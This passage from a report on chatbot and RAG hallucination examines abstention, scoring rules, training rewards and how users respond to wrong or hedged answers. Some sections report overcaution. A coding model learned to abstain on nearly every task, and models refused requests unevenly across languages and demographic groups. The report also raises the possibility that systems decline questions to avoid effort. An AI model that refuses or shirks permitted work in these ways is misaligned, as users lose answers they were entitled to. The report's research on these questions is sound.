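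Ozaki and colleagues conclude that Phi and Qwen can distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones. This has some support, since Phi-3.5 was more confident in its correct answers with the explanation than with unrelated text. But builders should worry that it was still far more confident with unrelated text than with no text.

This is better evidence than a fall in overall abstentions that passages can encourage false confidence, although it doesn't hold for every model. PMC-Llama's calibration improved with unrelated passages even as its accuracy fell. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy dropped from 59% to 21% even when it was given the supporting explanation, so the test format may not have suited some models. The models also had to choose one of four options, so they could not abstain. A working retriever returns passages closer to the topic, so the effect could differ in a RAG system.

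### Audits of public search tools and chatbots

Public products have additional problems because they search an open web that contains errors, old pages and copies of articles. In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

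The tools were wrong on more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. The information was available on the web, so these errors are mostly failures to find or use a source. Because identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual request, the error rate may not apply to ordinary questions.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with false claims circulating online. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that ten leading chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard links these changes to the spread of live web search.

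The same figures imply that the share of replies that avoided the false claim rose from 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse therefore depends on the penalty for an error. If a good reply earns one point, the 2025 chatbots score lower only when a false one loses more than about 0.8 points. The chatbots' models and the false claims tested also changed over the year, so the results can't be attributed to web search alone.

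A source can also be real but fail to support the answer. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 AI assistant replies to questions about the news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a report published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of replies. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of replies, while 20% had major accuracy problems.

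Citations may make errors harder to notice. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news and used its own model to grade the replies. The replies with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The citations need not cause the errors, since longer, more detailed replies may have both more citations and more chances to be wrong.

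Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several models had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims. Some did so even after Full Fact had published a correction online, so a missing source doesn't explain those errors. Because the charity tested claims it was already investigating, its examples are a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong in general.

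Full Fact's later report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is more systematic. Every day for ten weeks, staff asked chatbots the same 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation about the most sensitive topics. However, the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

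TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, gives several examples. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Asked when England last won a major football tournament, some chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days and answered 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

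In another error, Gemini calculated a false figure from two real ones. Asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026, it subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to and including 1 August, 14,526, to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes arrivals on 1 August. A reader would find both source figures, so checking that cited numbers exist is not enough when a system calculates new ones from them.

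A larger study by the Open Data Institute used more than 22,000 prompts about British public services. The chatbots rarely answered that they didn't know, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (2026). The article doesn't specify whether the chatbots could search the web, so it's unclear what retrieval contributed.

Legal research tools search curated databases of cases and statutes, which avoids most of the problems of searching the web. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University tested three of them on about 200 legal queries in *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of queries and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval.

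Retrieval helped here too, but much less than in the commercial test, where almost every question had a document that stated the answer. Often no single document answers a legal question, and a case that looks relevant may come from the wrong jurisdiction or no longer be good law. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17% of queries, but it gave incomplete replies, including refusals, to more than 60%. More than two in five of its complete replies were therefore hallucinations.

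## Does rewarding abstention change how models behave?

If models guess partly because tests reward guessing, scoring that rewards abstention should produce models that decline more of the questions they would get wrong. A scoring rule can do this by changing which model ranks first or, if developers train with it, by changing what a model learns. Kalai and colleagues' experiment in *Nature* tests only the effect on rankings. Other researchers have tested the effect on training, and their results vary much more.

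### Answering twice

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, having each model answer every question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This method lowered the accuracy of all four models, but it raised their scores when the questions stated a penalty for errors. Without this method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by declining every question.

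A made-up example shows why the ranking flips. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses at random among four answers, one of them right, on each of the other 40. On average it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Now suppose it answers each question twice and declines when the two answers differ. On the 40 questions where it guesses, it gives the right answer both times in one case out of 16 and the same wrong answer both times in three cases out of 16. On average it then gets 62.5 right and 7.5 wrong, and declines 30.

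| Penalty for an error (L) | Answering once | Answering twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 3 | −20 | 40 |
| 9 | −200 | −5 |

Answering twice prevents 22.5 wrong answers from this model but also loses 7.5 right ones. Accuracy reflects only the lost right answers. At a penalty of 9, even the more cautious version scores below zero, because the method doesn't detect errors that the model makes both times.

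Under a penalty of 3, a developer would keep the cautious version of Gemini 3 Pro that they would reject under accuracy scoring, which supports Kalai and colleagues' claim about incentives. But the researchers applied the abstention rule from outside the model, so the experiment can't show that a model trained under a penalty would learn to abstain on the right questions.

### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

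The easiest way to reward abstention is to describe the reward to the model. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, this hardly changed the behavior of 11 leading models, even when the stated penalty reached 100 points. Zong and colleagues found a much larger change in GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts. Their prompt listed scores of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also included a request for a confidence score and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

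Under these payoffs, an answer with probability q of being right is worth giving only if

q − (1 − q) > 0.4, which rearranges to q > 0.7.

GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions when it had no special instructions and 56% with this prompt. Only about 64% of its answers with this prompt were right. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%, more than 70% of those answers would have been right. The next table applies the announced payoffs to each prompt's results, per 100 questions.

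| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 45.3 | 51.7 | 3.0 | −5.2 |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 22.6 | 6.4 | 71.0 | 44.6 |
| Payoffs, confidence score and principles | 36.4 | 20.0 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| (Declining everything) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40.0 |

Announcing the payoffs in the prompt raised the score by 39 points, but declining every question would have scored higher. The prompt that simply invited "I don't know" answers, without mentioning payoffs, scored best. Without the 0.4 points for abstaining, the two prompts would have scored almost the same.

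Zong and colleagues found that the stated reward for abstaining had a stronger effect than any other part of their prompt, and that asking for a confidence score helped prevent indiscriminate refusals. So a stated reward can make a model more cautious, but GPT-5 mini did not adjust its caution to the threshold the reward implied.

### What models learn from rewards for correct answers

Developers now train many models on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as an error. Several studies have found that using accuracy scoring as a training reward makes models abstain less.

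*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary detail, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A small language model judged whether each reply counted as an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

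The researchers compared two reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in maths and science, the main subjects of their training, and often made up the missing information. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, it became more accurate but abstained no more often, and sometimes less. Tests of OpenAI's o1 with different amounts of reasoning gave mixed results.

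These two reasoning models are imperfect evidence about the effect of rewards, because both learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. Tülu 3 is a better case, since its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly rose as the model learned from example replies and then from preferences between pairs of replies, but it fell after the stage that rewarded correct answers. On questions with missing details, however, abstention dropped sharply when the model learned from example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples included few such questions.

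The habit of always producing an answer can carry over to unrelated tasks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues on models that can call tools, such as a search program. They tested requests for which the model had no tool, or only an unsuitable one. Training with rewards for reasoning made models more likely to call tools that weren't there, even when the training used only school maths problems and no tools.

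*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It tested four small open models before and after training them on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward only for correct answers. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in a set of maths word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training.

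The trained models may still be able to recognise an unanswerable question. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models register internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to say so, which is another example of the gap between monitoring and control. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, without many more needless refusals, which fits the possibility that models can recognise these questions.

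### Putting unanswerable problems into training

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training set with unanswerable problems, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by rewriting answerable ones. For example, it changed a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 to refer only to "some positive integers". The model being trained received a reward of 1 for solving an answerable problem or replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

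The table compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after each kind of training.

| Test | Answerable problems only | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable maths word problems: declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions: declined | 9% | 99% |
| School maths problems: correct | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500: correct | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023 competition problems: correct | 57% | 50% |

For this model, a fairly small change in the training set more than reversed the damage but lowered its accuracy somewhat. The change was not enough for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which still declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. That model learned to decline only when 30% of the problems in its training set were unanswerable.

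The 99% for factual questions doesn't show that the model can tell which ones to answer, because all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The answerable questions were all maths, so the study didn't test whether this model would still answer a factual question that has an answer, such as what the capital of Mauritania is.

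The reward also doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance in general. On an answerable problem that the model can't solve, guessing might earn 1, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Declining pays only because the problem might be faulty. Suppose a model gives a problem a probability u of being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability q if it is answerable. Answering earns (1 − u)q on average and declining earns u, so declining is better when

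u/(1 − u) > q.

If 10% of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should decline whenever its chance of solving the problem is below one in nine. If half are unanswerable, it should decline every problem. The share of unanswerable problems therefore affects caution in much the same way as an error penalty.

The results with higher shares of unanswerable training problems are consistent with this. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined about 98% of unanswerable test questions, but its average accuracy on answerable ones was 25%, compared with 36% when all the training problems were answerable. It didn't decline everything, so it must have learned some signs that a problem was faulty.

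A builder who trains a RAG system this way has to choose how often the training passages will lack the answer, which partly determines how readily the system will decline to answer. The builder also needs reliable labels. When Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the problems that o3-mini had altered, about 13% were unsuitable, for example because they still had an answer.

Joren and colleagues had much less success with a similar idea. They used "I don't know" as the answer in a fifth of their training examples, but their Mistral model abstained less than before. They trained the model to imitate given replies, whereas Shi and colleagues gave or withheld rewards for replies the model wrote itself. This could explain the difference, because the reward reflects what the model does when it gets a faulty question, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

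### Rewards with three values

For a model to learn to decline answerable questions when it doesn't know the answer, the reward must be higher for an abstention than for an error. TruthRL, a training method by Wei and colleagues (2025), gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is the scoring rule with L = 1 and a threshold of 50%.

The change matters most on questions the model can't answer. In this kind of training, the model writes several replies to each question, and the algorithm makes those that score above average more likely. Suppose seven of eight replies are wrong and one is "I don't know". If only correct answers are rewarded, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. With the three-valued reward, the abstention scores above average, so training makes it more likely. Wei and colleagues report that TruthRL reduced hallucinations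 by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

A reward for abstaining can also lead a model to abstain on almost every task. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a reward of 1 for a program that passed its tests, 0 for one that failed and 0.1 for abstaining. Under this scheme, attempting a task earns more on average than abstaining if the chance of success is above 10%. The trained model abstained on 97.5% of tasks, passed 1.5% and failed 1.0%. It attempted none of 400 tasks from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. After the same amount of training with no reward for abstaining, the model submitted faulty programs 62% of the time.

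The model abstained on nearly every task and earned about 0.11 points per task. It would have earned more by attempting every task if it could pass more than 11% of them. The reward alone therefore may not explain its near-constant abstention, which Agarwal and colleagues call a "degenerate low-risk policy".

The training algorithm, GRPO, may explain this. It compares eight attempts at each task and usually divides each attempt's distance from the group's average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven attempts fail and earn 0, and one abstains and earns 0.1, the average is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. The abstention then scores (0.1 − 0.0125)/0.033, or about 2.6. It would score the same if abstaining earned a full point, because the distance from the average and the standard deviation would both be ten times larger. On tasks where every other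 attempt fails, a small reward therefore pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a large one would. If the habit spreads to tasks the model could solve, it attempts them too rarely to learn that trying would earn more reward.

The collapse happened in one training run of one small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. In another of the study's setups, where a second model checked the code, the same 0.1 reward for abstaining did not cause a collapse. There the coding model lost a point when the checker caught a faulty program but earned 0.1, the same as for abstaining, when the checker missed the fault. After training, it still submitted faulty programs about 60% of the time, almost as often as before. So an abstention reward can have too much effect or almost none, depending on what else the training rewards.

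Agarwal and colleagues' preferred method changes the rewards during training according to how the two models are behaving. It cut the rate of faulty programs from 62% to 29%. On LiveCodeBench the rate was 57%, compared with 84% for a version with fixed rewards for correct work. But the model also abstained much more often there and passed fewer tasks overall than the fixed-reward version. By the researchers' own measure of value, it did worse than the original model. The willingness to abstain that it had learned on an easier mix of tasks did not suit LiveCodeBench.

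### Rewarding honest confidence

Training with a fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model, although the right threshold depends on who is asking and why. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by having the model always give an answer and state its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 90% confident earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 when it is right and loses 0.81 when it is wrong.

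The best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. Call that chance p. With probability p the reward is 1 − (1 − q)², and otherwise it is −q². The average is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward for any other q. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
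|---|---|
| 40% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

The first term of the formula, c, is needed to reward correct answers. A reward of only −(q − c)² would be highest for a model that gave obviously wrong answers with 0% confidence, the same loophole that Kalai and colleagues found in calibration scores. With c included, such answers earn 0, while an answer whose stated confidence equals its probability of being correct, p, earns p² on average. The model therefore still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

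Damani and colleagues report that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary training for correctness made calibration worse. With calibrated confidence scores, the film company could use the same model to answer questions about a dinner at 60% confidence or above and questions about a contract clause only at 95% or above.

The builder of a RAG system must also decide what "correct" means. If c is 1 whenever an answer is true, the model can get a high reward for answering confidently from parametric memory, even when the passages don't support the answer. A company that wants answers only from its files would have to set c to 1 only when the passages support the answer.

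### Whether the tests have changed

Kalai and colleagues doubt that developers will use training rewards that encourage caution while leaderboards penalise it, but some public tests now penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions. It adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, so a model that declines every question scores zero. According to Ravikumar, only three of the 36 models in the 2025 study that introduced the test scored above zero. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

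Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model answered wrongly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

In the commercial test in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Google's RAG product was wrong on 3.0% of questions and declined only 0.2%, so this formula gives it a rate of 94%. GPT-5.4 without documents gets a better rate, 78%, although it was wrong on 55.4% of questions. Among the questions a system fails to answer correctly, the rate measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. It is useful only alongside accuracy because it doesn't measure how often users will see a false answer.

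Anthropic's net score for Claude Opus 4.6 is another sign of adoption. Like the AA-Omniscience index, it sets the penalty at L = 1, which is too small for many medical and legal questions.

The most widely used tests have changed less. Ravikumar examined four that he describes as dominating leaderboards (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) and found that none gives credit for declining to answer. On MMLU and HellaSwag, which are multiple-choice, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average. All four tests date from 2019 to 2021, so they are a poor guide to what developers compete on now. But nine of the ten more recent benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey also gave no credit for declining.

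Old benchmarks can still influence new models because developers reuse their problems for training. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on school maths problems from GSM8K increased the number of calls to tools that weren't available. Changing how a leaderboard scores GSM8K wouldn't prevent this unless developers also changed the training reward.

Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks score correct, wrong and declined answers separately, and publish abstention rates and calibration alongside accuracy. He also wants results broken down by how capable each model is. These changes would help readers compare models even without an agreed penalty for wrong answers, since readers could apply their own to the three totals.

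Heavier penalties would also require cleaner tests. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in an average of 6.49% of MMLU's questions. Suppose each of those errors caused a right answer to be marked wrong. Under accuracy scoring, a model that knew everything would score 93.5%. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, its score would fall by 58.4 points to 35.1, and it could improve that score by learning to decline the questions the test marks wrongly.

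## When is no answer better than a doubtful one?

Experiments on language models cannot determine how heavily a test designer should penalise wrong answers. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how hard it is to get the answer elsewhere. Two people can accept the same evidence about models and still disagree about how often a system should decline to answer, because they have different questions in mind or because wrong answers and refusals affect them differently.

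### Trading coverage for fewer errors

A risk–coverage curve shows the error rate (the risk) a builder would have to accept to let a system answer a given share of questions (the coverage). To draw one, the builder has the system answer a set of test questions, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and works out the error rate if the system gave only the top 20% of its answers, the top 40% and so on.

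Suppose the film company does this with 100 questions.

| Answers, most confident first | Wrong in this group | Coverage so far | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 21 to 40 | 1 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 41 to 60 | 2 | 60% | 5% |
| 61 to 80 | 5 | 80% | 10% |
| 81 to 100 | 12 | 100% | 20% |

Withholding the 20 least confident answers removes 12 of the 20 errors and cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay at 20% however many answers were withheld, and declining would lose answers without making the rest more reliable. If confidence ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the error rate would stay at zero up to 80% coverage.

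Real curves can be flatter than this one. Şenol tried his self-questioning procedure on 300 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. When five models had to answer every question, they were wrong 41.2% of the time. With the procedure, they answered 83% of the questions and were wrong on 33.0% of those. Declining about a sixth of the questions cut the error rate by only a fifth.

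### Turning costs into a cut-off

The curve doesn't say where on it to stop. For that, the builder needs to put a cost on each outcome. Suppose a wrong answer about a contract costs the company 40, and passing the question to a colleague costs 5, in money, time or any other unit. If the system's answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 40(1 − p) on average. Answering is cheaper when

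40(1 − p) < 5, which rearranges to p > 1 − 5/40 = 87.5%.

This is another form of the correctness threshold t. Compared with passing the question on, a right answer saves 5 and a wrong one loses 35, so L is 7 and t is 7/8.

The cut-off applies to each answer, not to the average. At 80% coverage in the example, 90% of the company's answers are right overall, but only 15 of the last 20 are. Those five errors cost 200, while a colleague could have taken all 20 questions for 100, so the company should stop at 60% coverage even though the average at 80% looks good enough.

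If the colleague is wrong 5% of the time, the cost of passing a question on rises by 2 and the cut-off falls to 82.5%.

For a casual query, such as which year a film came out, a wrong answer might count as a loss of 2 and having to look it up elsewhere as a loss of 1. Answering is then better if the system is more than 50% likely to be right. For a question about the maximum dose of a drug, a wrong answer might count as a loss of 1,000 and having to ask a pharmacist as a loss of 5, so the threshold rises to 99.5%. The next table gives the total loss for each kind of question, assuming the system's answers are as reliable as in the first table.

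| Questions answered | Casual | Contract | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 | 80 | 400 | **400** |
| 40 | 62 | 340 | 1,300 |
| 60 | 46 | **320** | 3,200 |
| 80 | **36** | 420 | 8,100 |
| 100 | 40 | 800 | 20,000 |

No single setting suits all three. The best setting for casual queries raises the loss on medical ones to about 20 times its minimum, while the best setting for medical queries more than doubles the loss on casual ones. A compromise at 60% still leaves the loss on medical queries at eight times its minimum.

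A high cut-off is also hard to check. The 20 most confident answers in the example were all correct, but a system with a true error rate of 14% would get 20 correct answers in a row about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%, the company would need about 600 answers without a mistake.

Sometimes sending every question to a person costs less than using the system. At the contract costs, Şenol's models on Natural Questions would cost about 1,650 per 100 questions if they answered everything and 1,180 with his procedure, but sending every question to a person would cost 500. On TruthfulQA, where the models made far fewer mistakes, his procedure would cost 418, less than either answering everything (524) or sending every question to a person (500).

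Şenol also recommends choosing the threshold by weighing the harm from false answers against the harm from abstentions. People who agree can still choose different thresholds, because false answers and abstentions often harm different people. A company that runs a health chatbot pays the staff who take the questions it declines and, Xing argues, loses users who dislike refusals. A patient who acts on a wrong answer bears most of the harm. If the company counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold lower than the patient would.

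### What frequent abstention costs

The most obvious objection to abstention is that systems withhold good answers, as GPT-5 mini and some RAG products did in the tests described earlier. In Şenol's main test, about 69% of abstentions withheld a correct answer.

Whether that figure shows excessive caution depends on the costs. If the models had answered those questions, about 31% of the answers would have been wrong. At the contract costs, answering would have cost an average of 12.5 per question, against 5 for asking a colleague, so declining was right even though most of the withheld answers were correct. At the casual costs, answering would have cost about 0.6 and declining 1, so declining would have been a mistake.

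Models also seem to rarely refuse medical questions outright, though people might expect them to. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, examined 3,600 open-ended replies from each of four commercial models. GPT-5.4 explicitly refused about twice (0.06%), and Gemini-3-Flash never did. The benchmark counted a reply as a refusal only if it gave no substantive information, and a low refusal rate doesn't show that the models should have answered all those questions.

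Another objection is that declining can become a way to avoid work. A system that is not penalized for answering "the documents do not say" could give that answer to any question that needs a long search or several steps of reasoning. The coding model that Agarwal and colleagues trained to abstain on nearly every task came close to this, but direct evidence that deployed assistants decline to save effort is lacking. A builder who suspects this can ask the system for its best guesses on the questions it declined, as Zong and colleagues did.

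Refusals can also fall unevenly on different topics and people, and here researchers have measurements:

- GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, according to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Race or ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals. Gemini refused nothing in either language.
- Llama-3.1-8B sometimes refused to fill in a survey about abortion stigma while playing the part of a described person. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), it refused at least once in three runs for 61.2% of the characters with less than a high school education, but for only 4.2% of those with some college. No other model in the test refused.
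- Models more often refused harmful requests when the target was a historically marginalised group, such as transgender people, than when it was a majority group, as *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports.

All of these are safety refusals. They show that whether a model refuses can depend on a name or description unrelated to whether it can answer, but they don't measure how it behaves when evidence is missing. Claude Sonnet 4's results in *LIT-RAGBench* are more relevant, since it needlessly declined far more of the same questions in English than in Japanese.

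Even a perfect confidence cut-off would probably lead to more refusals for users who ask about people and places that rarely appear in a model's training text, because the model has less information about those subjects. Lowering the cut-off to equalize refusal rates would give these users more wrong answers. Adding better documents on those subjects would help these users more.

### What a confident wrong answer does to the reader

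The harm a wrong answer does depends on how the reader uses it. A reader who would have checked it anyway loses a few minutes. The preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, testing whether people keep their own doubts when a chatbot offers an answer.

Researchers asked every participant the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline any question. Some participants could also consult a chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined 36% of the questions and people with access to it declined 6%. The live chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of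 requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. In the second experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Access to the chatbot also made people less accurate. Across the experiments in which nothing was at stake, people without it were right 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%. Some must have accepted the chatbot's wrong answer to questions they would have answered correctly without it, because using it only for questions they would otherwise have left blank could not have lowered their accuracy. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it.

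The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, which is the scoring rule with L = 1. In the first experiment with payments, people without the chatbot were right 33% of the time and declined 21% of the questions, so they lost an average of about 8 cents over the six questions. People with the chatbot were right 17% of the time, declined 2% and lost about 38 cents, so both groups would have done better on average by declining every question.

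Payment made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the chatbot less often and were right more often when they had access to it. When a reminder of the payments appeared with every question, the share of questions that chatbot users declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% for people without the chatbot. The effect was similar when the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in many web searches.

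The participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments didn't know that the chatbot was almost always wrong, so it may have been sensible for them to rely on it. The researchers argue that it wasn't, because the tool was so unreliable. But someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to trust it on the next question, and the newer models the researchers tried often got most of these questions right. The experiments show that a wrong answer can override a reader's doubt, but they don't measure how often this happens with a chatbot that is right most of the time.

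They also didn't include a chatbot that admitted it didn't know, which would have directly tested whether abstention protects readers. IBM's news site, IBM Think, points out that they didn't test uncertainty labels or links to sources either.

A reply's tone can also affect how much readers trust it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". Builders can't assume that readers will catch an error just because it is large.

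For the film company, this makes a wrong answer more harmful. An employee who doesn't know what PGGB stands for would normally ask someone, but may not after reading that it stands for "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

### Replies between answering and declining

A system can also give an answer with a warning, ask a question, or report only the part it can support. These replies could save useful answers that a strict cut-off would lose, but whether they do depends on how people read them.

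According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), recent experiments show that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy. The exact wording matters. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite a study in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." had a weaker effect.

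A hedge helps readers only if the system uses it on the more doubtful answers, so hedging every answer doesn't help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research that found models hedge little and use hedging words inconsistently. If answers marked "probably" are right 95% of the time on one day and 60% on another, readers can't learn how much to trust them.

In principle, a stated probability is better than a hedge because each reader can apply their own cut-off. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared replies from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow the links in a reply or search the web before choosing between two answers. One group saw no uncertainty information and another saw a score for the whole reply. The score slightly lowered people's confidence in their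 own answers, from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, but it didn't make them more accurate. They were right 62% of the time with it and 66% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

More detailed scores did no better. A third group saw individual words coloured by how uncertain the model had been when it produced them, and agreed with the model more often than people who saw no scores (73% against 67%). A fourth group saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. They clicked a link in only 32% of trials, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, perhaps because looking at the diagram felt like checking the answer.

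The model produced the scores itself, and the researchers did not select for good ones because they wanted to reflect current methods, which are often overconfident. The experiment therefore fairly tests what a builder gets by adding a line to the prompt, but it is a poor test of well-calibrated probabilities. It also had no "don't know" option, and one of the main uses of a probability is to help people decide when to choose that option.

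When a request is ambiguous, asking a clarifying question can be better than answering or declining. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being right about PGGB. Using the contract figures, answering has an average loss of 8, and passing the question on has a loss of 5. If asking "Where did you see the initials?" adds a loss of 1 for the employee and raises the chance to 95%, the average loss is 3, made up of 1 for asking and 2 for the remaining risk of a wrong answer.

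Asking a question first also changes how people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement. For example, one lock suited people who wanted to install it themselves but would take two weeks to arrive.

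People who had answered questions were more satisfied and spent less time reading the recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 for the others. They also accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged, 52% compared with 39%.

People who were asked questions also accepted more of the sound recommendations, 76% against 61% in the other group. The gap in acceptance between sound and faulty recommendations was about the same in both groups, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation rather than worse at telling good from bad. Some of this was reasonable, because the assistant used their answers to choose options they preferred, while the other group got options picked at random. But a recommendation that suits someone's tastes can still miss their deadline. An assistant that asks a question should also restate the fixed requirements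 and show how its answer meets each one.

The system can report what the sources say and what they leave out. For the PGGB question, it could reply, "The files include an invoice for an annual PGGB subscription and a letter about a PGGB dinner, but they don't spell out the name." The files support every part of this reply, and it gives the employee somewhere to look next.

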